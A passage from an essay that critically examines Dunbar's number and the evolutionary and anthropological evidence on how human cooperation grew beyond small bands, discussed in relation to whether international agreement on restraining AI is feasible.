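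Dunbar thinks primates fall into four sets, which he calls grades, so a single line through all of them could understate how steeply group size rises with neocortex size within each grade. The same thing can happen with flat prices. If larger flats cost more within every city, but one city's flats are both larger and cheaper than another's, a single line through all the flats would rise too gently or even fall. Apes have more neocortex than monkeys that live in groups of the same size, so Dunbar gives apes their own line and uses it for humans.

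Both corrections address real problems, but either can go too far. If group size also depends on things like predators and food, much of the scatter on the graph does not come from errors in measuring brains, and a method that steepens the line to allow for measurement error will steepen it too much. Dunbar found the grades with a procedure that sorts similar points together, so it is unsurprising that separate lines fit them better than one line did. A separate line for the apes is not arbitrary, though, because they are a genuine branch of the family tree.

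### Four apes

The best match in the table is the last one, where Dunbar predicts an average human group size of 152.2, reports an actual average of 154, and calls the two indistinguishable. But he describes this grade as containing "all the apes and humans", and lists the line for apes alone separately. He therefore appears to have used the human figure to fit the line, which would bring the line closer to that figure. The line for apes alone is the fair test. It predicts 140, which is 9 per cent below 154 but still quite close, so circularity does not explain the whole agreement.

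A more serious weakness is that the ape line rests on four points: gibbons, gorillas, orang-utans and chimpanzees. A line can easily fit four points well by chance. Applying the standard formula to the slope and fit that Dunbar reports gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.8 to 8.1 for the slope. Every slope in the table falls within that interval, so the ape data are not enough to tell which line is right.

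Dunbar's own earlier work casts doubt on two of the four points. In 1993 he noted that gibbons and orang-utans live in much smaller groups than their brains would allow, and he attributed this to their ecology. If he is right, their group sizes are poor evidence of the largest groups their brains could manage, and a line that depends on them cannot measure that limit.

### Which interval?

Dunbar also objects that Lindenfors and colleagues made the uncertainty look larger than it is by reporting a "confidence interval" when they needed a "prediction interval". For the first line in the table, he puts the confidence interval at 25.7 to 245.5 and the prediction interval at 56.2 to 121.6.

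In standard usage, the names are reversed. A confidence interval shows how precisely the data determine the regression line. A prediction interval shows where a single new case is likely to fall, and it is always wider because individual cases scatter around the line.

The wide interval is the right one for humans, and it is compatible with groups of 30 or of 240. It shows where any single genus with a ratio of 4.1 might fall, while the narrow interval is for the average of many imaginary genera with that ratio. Dunbar prefers the narrow one because he wants to predict the human average rather than the full range of human groups. But every point in his data is already the average for one genus, and those averages scatter around the line. The human average is one more point of the same kind, so predicting it requires the wide interval.

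This also weakens Dunbar's case against ordinary regression. He argues that the method must be wrong because the actual human average of 154 lies outside its interval, but that average is well inside the wide interval and outside only the narrow one.

Lindenfors and his colleagues replied to Dunbar on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. They said that they had reached the same conclusion by several methods, and that reduced major axis regression overcorrects the slope. When they applied it to their own data, they got a predicted human group size of 289.8, with an interval from 226.0 to 371.6. With only monkeys and apes included, the prediction was 404.1. Neither interval contains 150, which matters more than the width they stressed. Dunbar had obtained 148, 158 and 132 by the same method at different times, so the answer seems to depend heavily on which animals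 the researcher includes.

### Did group life make primate brains large?

Other researchers have questioned the social brain hypothesis itself, including DeCasien, Williams and Higham in their 2017 paper *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. Lindenfors and colleagues add that most research on primate societies explains group size by food, predators, infanticide and competition for mates rather than by the neocortex.

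In his "Thirty Years On" essay, Dunbar replies that diet and group size belong to one causal chain, in which a richer diet lets a species grow a larger brain and a larger brain lets it live in larger groups. He therefore objects to a statistical model that treats the two as rival explanations of brain size, which is a fair criticism. He also says that such a model assumes causes can act backwards in time, because an animal's brain finishes growing before the animal has an adult social life. That is true of an individual animal, but the hypothesis concerns evolution over many generations, in which group living could come before larger brains.

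In 2019 Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind published *Whatever you want*. They wrote on The Conversation that researchers can find almost any correlation between primate brains and primate lives by choosing which data to include, because the variables are noisy and closely related to one another. Dunbar concludes instead from the study that swapping the predictor and the outcome in a regression changes the question and therefore the answer. He may be right that theory favours one direction. Even so, a correlation that appears or disappears depending on the choice of variables is a poor basis for an exact number.

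Dunbar is also right that the origin of large brains does not settle whether brain size limits group size today. Brains could have grown because of diet and still impose a social limit. For more direct evidence, Dunbar cites more than a dozen brain-imaging studies in which people or monkeys with larger social networks also had a larger default mode network, a set of connected brain regions involved in managing relationships. This suggests a link between brains and social lives within a species, without extrapolating between species. But activity changes the brain, so a busy social life may enlarge these regions as well as depend on them. A correlation between individuals also does not establish a maximum group size.

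Dunbar's latest full statement of the theory, *Structural and Cognitive Mechanisms of Group Cohesion in Primates*, is less about a single number and starts from the costs of living together. Crowding causes stress, which lowers females' fertility, and animals that feed and rest at different times drift apart. He argues that primates got past a series of "glass ceilings" on group size, first by forming chains of grooming partners, then by grooming more, and finally by evolving better self-control and a better grasp of what others intend. To test the last step, he compared primates in small and larger groups on four measures of brain and cognition. Those in larger groups did better on all four, but only two of the differences were statistically significant on their own, and the data on reading intentions covered just seven genera.

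The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article in November 2025 with 27 commentaries, several of which dispute that cognition sets the limit on group size. In *Removing the glass ceilings*, Papadopoulos, Andrews and Michlich (2025) reject the assumption that animals live in small groups mainly because they cannot live in larger ones. *What human trust networks reveal about cognitive mechanisms of group cohesion*, by Acedo-Carmona and Gomila, draws on their fieldwork in Ghana and Mexico. They found that people cooperated more with partners they did not personally trust when their network contained well-connected individuals who trusted one another, and they argue that the structure of such networks implies no maximum group size. In northern Ghana, scarce resources led different ethnic groups to cooperate more. This evidence comes from only one region, but it suggests that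 scarcity does not always set groups against each other.

Other commentators accept that memory and attention are limited and ask how people manage anyway. Hu, Xia and FeldmanHall (2025), in *Mental abstraction aids group cohesion in large social networks*, suggest that people carry a rough mental map of who is connected to whom instead of storing every tie. Hamilton (2025), in *What problem does a fractal social network solve?*, argues that the information needed to track every relationship in a group of N people grows with N², but only with N log N if the group consists of smaller groups nested inside larger ones. When a group grows from 150 people to 1,500, the first amount increases 100-fold and the second about 15-fold. Dunbar (2025), in *Unpacking social complexity*, replied that some of the commentators had misunderstood the social brain hypothesis.

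### How many people does a person know?

Researchers can also measure the size of people's social networks directly, without using data from other primates. Dunbar's *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) lists average network sizes from many different samples. Networks averaged 153.5 people based on Christmas card lists, 143.7 based on wedding guest lists, and 134.3 based on the phone calls of 26,680 Europeans. The average across all the samples is 154. His later essay adds a sample of 61 million people with an average network of 149.

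These results are less impressive together than they look, because they count different things. The Christmas figure includes everyone in each household that received a card. Others count email contacts, Facebook friends or co-authors of scientific papers, and the averages range from 78 to 250. Dunbar insists that his number applies to "quality relationships", not acquaintances, but a list of Facebook friends usually contains both.

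One early study shows how much the estimate depends on the method. Killworth and colleagues (1984) gave 40 people descriptions of 500 imaginary strangers around the world and asked which of their acquaintances could help pass a message to each. The participants named 134 acquaintances on average, close to Dunbar's prediction. But they were still naming new ones as the list went on, and the researchers calculated that a long enough list would have produced about 250. In 1993 Dunbar suggested that the larger figure might include more distant acquaintances.

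Later researchers got higher numbers by asking people how many members they knew of groups whose size was already on record, such as people with a particular first name. This avoids asking them to list everyone they know. For example, if one person in a thousand were called Rose and respondents knew 0.3 Roses on average, the average network would have about 300 people. Using methods of this kind, Bernard, Killworth and their colleagues estimated the average American's network at about 290 people. McCormick, Salganik and Zheng (2010), in *How many people do you know?*, put it at about 600.

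Dunbar does not claim that people can know only 150 others, so these estimates do not contradict him. He describes personal networks as a series of layers, each about three times the size of the one inside it. A person has about five intimate friends, then roughly 15 good ones, then 50, and so on through 150 to the 1,500 or so whose names they know, with an outermost layer of 5,000. Averages of 290 or 600 acquaintances fit this scheme but do little to confirm it, because almost any other number would fit too. When each layer is about three times the size of the last, almost any count is within a factor of two of some layer.

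A similar problem affects the evidence on communities. In Dunbar's 1993 survey of hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers, overnight camps averaged 38 people, tribes averaged 1,155, and clans or villages fell in between. The clans and villages averaged 148 in the nine societies with accurate counts, almost exactly as predicted. But Dunbar was checking whether any kind of group was consistently of the predicted size, so a prediction of 40 would have matched the camps, and one of 1,100 the tribes. He did have a reason to prefer the clans and villages: their members knew one another personally and would help in a fight, which is what he thought primate groups were for. The match is some evidence for the prediction, but much weaker evidence than if he had chosen the kind of group before looking.

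Dunbar also treats the number's practical use as evidence for it, since businesses bear the consequences of their mistakes. His example is the Swedish tax authority, which he says gave each officer 150 clients. Lindenfors and colleagues describe the same reform as a limit of 150 people per office, and remark that it seems to assume the staff have no family or friends outside work. An organisation can adopt a number because its managers have read about it, so neither version shows that the number is right.

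The counts do support the looser conclusion that people have many more acquaintances than friends and that nobody can keep up close relationships with thousands of others. The brain may not be the only reason. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists time and motivation alongside memory and cognitive ability.

### What a limit of 150 would limit

Even if Dunbar is right that nobody can maintain more than about 150 meaningful relationships, this limits the size of a group only if the group depends on all its members knowing each other well.

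The Hutterites, a religious community who farm together in North America, divide a settlement when it reaches about 150 people. In Dunbar's account, they explain that peer pressure alone can't keep order in a larger one, and that they would rather split than create a police force. So they know of another way to run a larger community and have decided against it. Dunbar also cites the company, the smallest independent unit of a modern army, as evidence for his number because it has 100 to 200 soldiers. But every army also joins its companies into much larger forces, in which most soldiers never meet.

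Dunbar has never claimed that human societies stop at 150, and in 1993 he explained how they grow larger. Language lets people sort strangers into types and teach one another how to treat each type, so someone who sees a sheriff's badge knows how to behave towards its wearer without having met them. In a recent article, Dunbar writes that people came to live in very large settlements without further growth in brainpower, by adding one social institution after another as the settlements grew. Moffett (2025), in *What is a society?*, likewise argues that members of a society can recognise one another by shared marks of identity, so brain size need not limit the society's size.

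Dunbar also warned in 1993 that large groupings hold together less well than small ones, and that most great empires have eventually collapsed. This is a reason to think that cooperation among strangers is fragile and that psychology makes global coordination harder, but it doesn't show that coordination is impossible. Empires often lasted for centuries, and an agreement on AI would be worth having even if it held for only a few decades. The agreement also wouldn't need the kind of loyalty that holds a clan together. The parties would only have to comply, which they might do out of self-interest or because inspectors would catch them if they cheated.

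A treaty's negotiators could all know one another within Dunbar's limit, since ten delegations of twelve people come to 120. Far more engineers, officials and inspectors would carry out the agreement, and most of them would be strangers to one another. But an inspector needs the authority to enter a data centre, a way to measure what its chips are doing, and somebody to report to, not a stable personal relationship with the people who run it.

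## How did cooperation grow beyond small bands?

The fatalist argument assumes that natural selection shaped human minds in small, often rival bands. If people in those bands dealt only with relatives and close companions, working with strangers is a recent habit with little support in human nature. If they regularly worked with people they hardly knew, selection had a long time to adapt human minds to it.

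### Who lived in a forager band?

*Co-residence patterns in hunter-gatherer societies show unique human social structure* (Hill, Walker and colleagues, 2011) compared who lived with whom among 5,067 people in 32 societies of foragers, who live by hunting, fishing and gathering. The average person lived in a band with about 28 adults, but most members of a band were not genetically related. Sons and daughters could each stay in their parents' band or leave, and adult brothers and sisters often lived together, which brought in spouses and the spouses' relatives. Hill and colleagues conclude that the evolutionary benefits of helping relatives cannot explain how much foragers cooperate. In a university announcement, *Anthropologists link human uniqueness to hunter-gatherer group structure* (2011), Kim Hill called cooperation among large groups of non-kin "something extremely rare in nature".

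People also moved freely between bands. For *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* (2014), Hill, Wood and colleagues asked Ache adults in Paraguay and Hadza adults in Tanzania whether randomly chosen people of their own sex from across the tribe had ever shared meat with them, slept in their camp, or made a tool in front of them. The chance that a given pair did any one of these things in a given year was between 5 and 29 per cent. From these rates, the researchers estimated that a man sees more than 300 other men make tools during his life, while a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. Ritual ties, such as having washed or held someone as a newborn, raised the rates more than kinship did. The Ache were recalling life some forty years earlier, so some answers may be wrong. Each sample came from a single people of fewer than a thousand with a common language, so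 the study doesn't show that people also moved freely between tribes.

*Variability in the organization and size of hunter-gatherer groups* (Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2019) challenges the usual description of mobile foragers as living in small communities. A camp of thirty could be part of a much larger society. *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) describes a festival of the Arrernte of central Australia that lasted more than four months and drew people from every part of a tribe of about 2,000, and sometimes from other tribes.

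### Hunts, weirs and battles

Boyd and Richerson's *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies* collects cases in which hundreds of foragers did hard or dangerous work together. In 1771 the explorer Thomas Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people hunting caribou near the Coppermine River in Arctic Canada, using a driveline, which is a long row of stones or fencing that steers a herd towards waiting hunters. Every spring the Yurok of California built a wooden weir across the Klamath River to catch salmon. Several hundred men cut the timber and about 70 built the weir. On the island of Mer, between Australia and New Guinea, a typical stone fish trap took about 4,300 trips to carry the stone, and fish could escape until it was finished. In each case one person's labour made little difference to the result, so anyone could have stayed at home and still hoped for a share of the food.

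Foragers also fought in large numbers. In the early nineteenth century, 350 to 400 Iñupiaq men attacked a village of about 600 people in north-western Alaska. But some foragers had rules for ending wars. When a group in northern California went to war over a trespass, older men went along to urge a settlement, and both sides brought valuables to the battlefield because they expected to pay compensation that day. Each death increased the compensation owed. Fighting usually stopped after one or a few casualties, and once the two sides had settled, they traded whatever goods were left over.

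This kind of cooperation may be hundreds of thousands of years old. At a site in Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine some 8,500 years ago, and archaeologists have estimated from the amount of meat that about 150 people took part. In Germany, Neanderthals seem to have killed a herd of reindeer in a single drive about 54,000 years ago. Bones from a Spanish cave suggest at least two mass kills of bison around 400,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* existed. Estimates of how many hunters took part rely more on guesswork at older sites.

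Boyd and Richerson admit that they looked for cases of large-scale cooperation rather than sampling at random. Their cases can show that mobile foragers were able to cooperate in groups of hundreds, but not how often they did. Hunting together is also easier than joint restraint on AI would be, because a hunt provides meat within days and the hunters can refuse a share to anyone who stayed away.

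Boyd and Richerson use their evidence to argue that cooperation in large groups is too old to be an evolutionary mistake. Some evolutionary psychologists think people are kind to strangers because their minds are suited to life in a band of 20 or 30. Nearly everyone you met there was somebody you would meet again, so generosity benefited the giver, and people go on being generous in cities where it doesn't. Both sides are trying to explain why modern people cooperate with strangers so much. If the cause is a mismatch between evolved minds and modern life, then the mismatch widens cooperation in this case, rather than limiting it as the fatalist theory claims.

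### What recent foragers can and cannot show

Researchers cannot observe bands from the Pleistocene, which ended about 11,700 years ago, so they reason from foragers whom travellers and anthropologists met in the last few centuries. Those foragers, however, lived among kinds of societies that did not exist in the Pleistocene, and Singh and Glowacki give several examples of the effects. Farmers and states had already occupied rich river valleys such as the Nile's. The Penan of Borneo, whom outsiders thought especially primitive, seem to have lived in small mobile groups in order to gather forest products for Chinese traders. The !Kung of southern Africa, the group most often used as a model for Stone Age people, apparently had hereditary leaders whose authority declined after herders moved into their land in the 1920s. The small, equal, mobile band may therefore be partly a product of the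 modern world.

Singh and Glowacki propose that societies in the Late Pleistocene, from about 129,000 years ago, varied widely, and that some were large, settled and unequal. They list settled or partly settled foragers in 34 regions. The Calusa of Florida, who lived mainly on fish, had a hereditary ruler, professional soldiers and a territory larger than Switzerland. About 3,260 years ago, at Poverty Point in Louisiana, about 2,000 labourers with 1,000 people supporting them built a huge earth mound in under three months.

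Most of the 34 examples are younger than the Pleistocene, however. For earlier times, Singh and Glowacki argue by analogy: rich and reliable food supports large, settled groups among recent foragers, and people were gathering shellfish intensively on the southern African coast by about 130,000 years ago, so some of them probably lived in such groups too. This is reasonable, but shell heaps don't show how many people cooperated or who led them. The safest conclusion is that our ancestors often slept in small camps and belonged to larger societies, whose size and form nobody knows well. This supports the first premise much less than the fatalist's argument requires.

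### Relatives and repeated favours

Large-scale cooperation still needs an explanation, because each person would usually do better by letting others do the work. Evolutionary biologists have two standard answers, but both quickly fail as groups grow.

The first is kinship. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping others can spread when

r × B > C

where C is what the help costs the helper, B is what the recipient gains, both counted in surviving offspring, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is 1/2, and for first cousins it is 1/8. Suppose help costs the helper one child and gains the recipient three. For a sibling, 1/2 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1, so the gene spreads. For a cousin, 1/8 × 3 is 0.375, and it does not. A cousin would have to gain more than eight children. For an unrelated person r is close to zero, and no realistic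 benefit is large enough. As most people in a forager band were not close relatives, Hamilton's rule cannot account for cooperation even there.

The second answer is repeated dealing, which the biologist Robert Trivers called reciprocal altruism. Two neighbours take turns helping each other, and each stops for good if the other ever refuses. Say that each round a favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, and that after every round there is a chance w that they will meet again. Two people who keep helping each gain 2 per round, which adds up to 2/(1 − w) on average. Someone who takes a favour and gives nothing back gains 3 once and nothing afterwards. Helping pays better when

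2/(1 − w) > 3, which means w > 1/3.

Helping is worth more than cheating only if w, the chance that two neighbours will meet again, exceeds the cost of the favour divided by its benefit. If that chance is 90 per cent, helping is worth 20 and cheating 3. If it is 20 per cent, helping is worth only 2.5, less than the 3 from cheating.

Repeated dealing works for pairs because each person can punish a cheat by withdrawing help from that cheat alone. In a group that builds a weir together, the only way to withdraw help is to stop building, which also hurts everyone who did their share. Boyd and Richerson point out that people who rely on this threat must be very intolerant of shirking, which makes cooperation fragile. If everyone is willing but each person misses 2 per cent of rounds through illness or a misunderstanding, a pair gets through a round without a lapse 96 per cent of the time, a group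 of 30 only 55 per cent, and a group of 300 about 0.2 per cent. If one lapse ends the cooperation, the large group stops cooperating almost at once, but if members forgive lapses, shirkers can pass off their absences as accidents.

Such an arrangement is also hard to start. If one person in ten is willing to cooperate on these terms, the chance that a random partner is willing is one in ten. The chance that all 29 other members of a random group of 30 are willing is one in 10²⁹.

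### Reputation and punishment

Reputation helps because someone other than the recipient can repay a favour. Martin Nowak, a mathematical biologist, found that this works only if the chance of knowing another person's record exceeds what the helper gives up divided by what the recipient gains. The condition is much like the one for repeated dealing. With the same favour as before, people would need to know each other's records more than a third of the time. Foragers could meet that condition across a whole tribe. When Hill, Wood and colleagues showed the Hadza photographs of people chosen from 42 camps, 72 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women could name the person. In a city of a million, gossip alone can't tell people enough about each other, so they also rely on records such as credit histories and professional licences.

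Punishment can single out the shirker, but somebody has to do the punishing. Boyd and Richerson imagine a battle with 300 fighters on one side, one of whom hangs back, which hardly affects the outcome. A fighter who confronts him bears the whole risk of a fight, while the other 298 share the benefit, so each would prefer that someone else did it. Economists call a person who cooperates but leaves the punishing to others a second-order free rider. In a small group, one more reliable fighter may matter enough to make disciplining the shirker worth the trouble. For warfare, Boyd and Richerson cite an estimate that this self-interested motive to punish can fail in groups as small as three dozen.

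People still punish on behalf of others. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, coded 3,961 passages from anthropologists' accounts of 60 mostly non-industrial societies. They estimate that third parties punished offenders in about 94 per cent of the societies and victims retaliated in about 67 per cent. Some of these societies had no courts or police. Among the Mbuti of central Africa, for example, a whole camp would ridicule or shun an offender. The researchers selected passages relevant to punishment, so their figures show how widespread the practice is, but not how often people use it or how well it works.

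Laboratory evidence on how well punishment promotes cooperation is mixed. The review *Punishment* describes an analysis of experiments in 18 societies, which found that the option to punish raised cooperation more where people were wealthier and trusted one another more. It also found signs that journals had favoured positive results. Punishment may work best in societies that already cooperate fairly well, which would make it less useful to rivals who start with no trust.

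### The Turkana raids

The best-documented case of punishment sustaining cooperation in a large group comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in northern Kenya who have no central government of their own. They raid neighbouring peoples for cattle. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd wanted to know why men join these raids and stay to fight, since a man who hangs back still belongs to the group that benefits.

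Mathew did the fieldwork over nine and a half months between 2008 and 2010. According to the study's *Supporting Information*, she recruited herders in a market town near the ethnic border because raids made the surrounding settlements too dangerous. Phys.org reported in *Study of East African group suggests punishment could sustain large-scale cooperation* (2011) that she and Boyd interviewed 118 men and analyzed 88 recent raids. The raiding parties had several hundred warriors, who were not relatives or everyday companions.

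At least one man deserted before the fighting in 43 per cent of the raids, and in 45 per cent at least one man behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. These are percentages of raids, not of men, so a raid with one deserter among 300 counts the same as a raid with fifty. The community punished cowards and deserters informally. Men usually tied the offender to a tree and beat him, and the community could also fine him.

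Mathew (2017), in *How the second-order free rider problem is solved in a small-scale society*, explains why Turkana warriors take the trouble to punish cowards. The job falls to a man's age-mates, a close group born within four to seven years of one another who herd and raid together. Mathew read Turkana adults short stories about a warrior who sees another man act as a coward, and varied what the warrior did next. People disapproved more of a warrior who let the coward off than of one who punished him properly. They disapproved even more strongly of a warrior who punished too harshly or punished an innocent man. They also thought it wrong to punish someone without consulting others.

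So the Turkana have rules about enforcement as well as fighting. A man who ignores cowardice loses some standing, so he has a reason to punish it, and because the age-mates act together, none of them has to face the offender alone. The evidence for this loss of standing is weaker than the rest because it consists of reactions to stories. Mathew found no actual case of the Turkana punishing somebody for failing to punish. She suggests that such failures may be rare, or that milder disapproval is enough.

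Mathew and Boyd claim only that punishment sustains the raids "at least in part", and interviews about past raids could hardly support a stronger claim. Even so, the raids are evidence against the view that cooperation among strangers requires a state or personal friendship, because the Turkana risk their lives for an ethnic group of at least half a million people. They do so to rob and kill members of other groups, so the raids also show that cooperation within a group can harm people outside it.

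### Norms and paid monitors

Turkana boys learn what counts as cowardice and who may punish it. A norm is a learned rule about how people should behave, with disapproval or worse for those who break it. The review *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* explains that once a community reliably punishes violations, following the norm is in each person's own interest, so nobody has to be especially generous. The norm may not be a good one. Boyd and Richerson note that people can punish someone in the same way for wearing the wrong clothes.

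Larger societies go further and make enforcement a job. *Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* describes a range of arrangements, from third parties punishing however they like to something like a modern tenancy agreement, where both sides know the penalties in advance and the public pays for the officials who impose them. The Turkana fall somewhere in between, with organised punishment but no paid officials.

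The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people build such arrangements for themselves. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes the Swiss village of Törbel, whose farmers share summer pastures high in the mountains. Each farmer would gain by sending up more cows, but if they all did, the pastures would be overgrazed. A rule from 1517 lets a farmer send only as many cows as he can feed through the winter, which neighbours can easily check. A village official fines offenders and keeps half of each fine. This solves the second-order problem because the fines pay him to enforce the rule.

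Ostrom compared communities that had kept fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems going for generations with others that had failed. The lasting ones tended to share eight features:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people take out is in proportion to what they put in.
- Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
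- Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Governments respect the users' right to make their own rules.
- In large systems, small organisations handle local matters inside larger ones.

She was careful not to generalize too far from her cases, which involved between 50 and 15,000 people, each within a single country. Most of the communities could ultimately appeal to a court, while states that made an agreement on AI would have no government above them. But the list describes arrangements that people can copy, none of which requires users to have unusual genes or to be fond of each other.

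In *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life*, Dunbar (2022) found that the homicide rate among hunter-gatherers rises steadily with the size of the group living together. Among farmers in permanent villages it did not keep rising with group size, a difference he links to institutions for managing quarrels. This comparison cannot prove that institutions kept the peace, since villages that were already peaceful may have survived long enough to develop them. Still, we would expect this pattern if living in crowds is hard on people and rules can compensate for it.

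### Restraining would-be rulers

*Evaluating social contract theory in the light of evolutionary social science* describes the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's explanation for why many small foraging societies have no bosses. He argues that foragers want to dominate as much as anyone does, but they want even more to avoid being dominated, so the rest of the group unites to restrain any man who tries to dominate them. They begin with mockery and gossip. If he persists, they may ignore his orders, drive him out or, in extreme cases, kill him.

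Chimpanzees also form coalitions against a dominant male, but these are usually small and brief. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution*, which models such alliances mathematically, attributes the human version to greater intelligence. People who can remember past conflicts, attract allies and keep a complicated coalition together can reverse the usual hierarchy, so that the group controls its strongest members.

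This evolved disposition favours restraint, and fatalists rarely mention it. If a company or a government seemed likely to gain unchecked power through AI, people would not need to overcome their nature to object. But the disposition has limits. People find it easier to restrain others than themselves, and a state that fears domination by a rival may race ahead because of that fear. A band also had to act while it was still stronger than the bully. Boehm's evidence is selective too, since his database of 150 foraging societies leaves out settled and hierarchical ones. Singh and Glowacki think such societies belong in any account of the human past, and the Calusa, for example, did not restrain their ruler.

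### Fairness towards strangers

If natural selection had fixed how people treat strangers, we would expect similar behaviour everywhere. Joseph Henrich and colleagues tested this in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), with experiments in 15 populations, from foragers and herders to wage earners in the United States. In the simplest experiment, a person received about a day's local wage and could give any part of it to an anonymous partner, and nobody would learn who had given what. In another version, a third person could spend their own money to fine a player who gave too little.

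Average gifts ranged from about a quarter of the money in some populations to nearly half in others. Gifts were larger where households bought more of their food instead of growing, hunting or gathering it, which the researchers used to measure how much people depended on markets. Followers of a world religion (Christianity or Islam) also gave more on some measures. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish a low offer.

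One explanation is that people who buy and sell every day learn norms for dealing fairly with strangers. Or markets may grow where people are already fair. The experiments paired people with anonymous partners from their own community, so they did not measure how people treat foreigners, let alone enemies. But people tested in the same way behaved very differently in different societies, which is hard to reconcile with a single fixed limit on cooperation.

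### War, gods and large states

Because experiments cannot show how villages became empires, historians and social scientists have built Seshat, a databank that records features of past societies, such as their population, levels of government, weapons and religion, century by century. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (2022), Peter Turchin and colleagues used it to test 17 possible causes of the growth of large, complex states. The two that stood out were productive agriculture and military technology, particularly iron weapons and cavalry. They argue that states with dangerous neighbours had to grow and organise themselves or be conquered.

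An earlier Seshat study shows how easily data of this kind can mislead. Some psychologists had proposed that belief in moralizing gods, who watch people and punish wrongdoing, made large societies possible because believers behave well even when no human is looking. But in 2019 Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues reported in *Nature* that, across 414 societies, moralizing gods appeared after the sharpest growth in complexity, typically once a society had passed about a million people.

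Bret Beheim and colleagues, some of whom had developed the theory the paper disputed, then examined its data. For more than half of the entries, nobody knew whether people had believed in moralizing gods, and the analysis had counted every unknown as a "no". Early societies often left no writing, so their gods would be counted as absent even if people had worshipped them. Beheim and colleagues showed that the paper's conclusion depended on this choice. Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in 2021 and later published a new analysis, with more data and a different treatment of the unknowns, which again concluded that moralizing gods appeared after societies became complex.

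They may be right, but neither order of events is well supported, because the evidence is poorest for the centuries that would settle the question. The finding about war has stronger evidence behind it, since iron and horse bones survive better than traces of belief. Even so, a correlation across centuries could have other causes.

### Selection, self-interest or force?

Researchers offer three main explanations for why cooperation kept growing. They all agree that norms and institutions matter but disagree about what made the successful ones spread.

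Supporters of cultural group selection think cooperation grew through competition between groups. On this view, groups whose customs promote cooperation win wars, attract migrants, have more children or are imitated, so their customs spread even if their members' genes do not. *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* tests the idea among four herding peoples in northern Kenya, including the Turkana, who compete for pasture and water and sometimes raid one another. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose norms resembled their own, as the theory predicts. But groups that deal with each other peacefully may also come to share norms, which would produce the same pattern.

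Others think individual self-interest is enough to explain how cooperation grew. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) argues that earlier models overstated how much punishers lose. In its simulations, punishers don't have to respond to every offence, and the people they punish can learn to cooperate, which benefits the punisher. Cooperation then evolves without any competition between groups. The simulations show only that cooperation could have evolved this way. Ostrom's villagers, and the Californians who set prices for injuries to avoid feuds, are real examples of people who built institutions because they could see what they would gain.

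The third explanation is force. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State* (1970), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro argued that states arose where mountains, sea or desert hemmed people in, so the losers of a war could not move away and had to submit. Rulers then made strangers work together by taxing, conscripting and enslaving them. Singh and Glowacki describe a milder version among foragers, where whoever controls the best fishing or hunting ground can take a share from everyone else, up to the point where the others would do better to leave.

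These explanations are compatible, and all three probably contributed to most large societies. A conquering ruler may impose peace, find that courts bring in more tax than plunder does, and then see neighbours copy the courts. The mix matters for AI because nobody is in a position to conquer the world and impose an agreement, and it is unclear whether growth through rivalry could ever include every rival. That leaves institution building out of self-interest, which is possible between states that cannot defeat one another but has the fewest examples on a very large scale.

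### Same genes, larger groups

Genetic change can have played only a small part in the growth of cooperation. Ten thousand years ago, the largest group whose members recognised common rules probably numbered in the thousands. Today India and China each have about 1.4 billion citizens, who mostly drive on the correct side of the road, accept the same banknotes and pay taxes to people they will never meet. Humans kept evolving during that period, and the ability to digest milk as an adult became common in several populations. But nobody has found a genetic change that would explain such a large increase in cooperation. Some of the growth also happened far too quickly for genetic change to explain it. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, yet they shared a currency by 1999, about two generations later.

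This is the most direct evidence so far against the strong reading of the second premise, which says that evolution sets limits to cooperation that no custom, law or institution can move. Customs, laws and institutions have repeatedly moved those limits among people with much the same inherited psychology. A fatalist could be right that there is a ceiling humanity has not yet reached, but the evidence for it would have to come from something other than life in small bands, since people passed that limit long ago.

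The pace of this growth is more worrying. Cooperation took thousands of years to expand, often shrank again when states collapsed, and much of the growth came through conquest. Törbel's farmers could work out their grazing rules over generations because a bad year meant losing only some grass. People who want to restrain AI have to do in years what earlier societies did in centuries. Unlike most of those societies, though, they can copy inspection, graduated penalties and paid enforcement from existing institutions.

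## Does competition between groups prevent cooperation among all of them?

Cultural group selection works through rivalry between groups. If it explains how people came to cooperate in their millions, cooperation may not extend to humanity as a whole, which has no rival. This is a better argument for pessimism than the lizard brain or the limit of 150, because it is consistent with people cooperating on an enormous scale.

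A calculation with invented numbers shows how the mechanism works. Two groups have 100 people each, with 80 cooperators in the first and 20 in the second. Everyone leaves more successors (children or imitators) when more of their group cooperates, but cooperators leave slightly fewer than the others in their group. A person who does not cooperate leaves 1 + p successors, where p is the share of cooperators in the group, and a cooperator leaves 0.9 + p.

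| | Cooperators at the start | Cooperators one round later |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 79% |
| Second group | 20% | 19% |
| The two groups together | 50% | 54% |
| Everyone in a single group of 200 | 50% | 48% |

The share of cooperators falls within each group but rises overall, because the more cooperative group grows from 100 to 172 while the other reaches only 118. If there were only one group, nothing would offset the fall within it. The argument about humanity treats states as the people and the planet as the single group.

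### Only one patch

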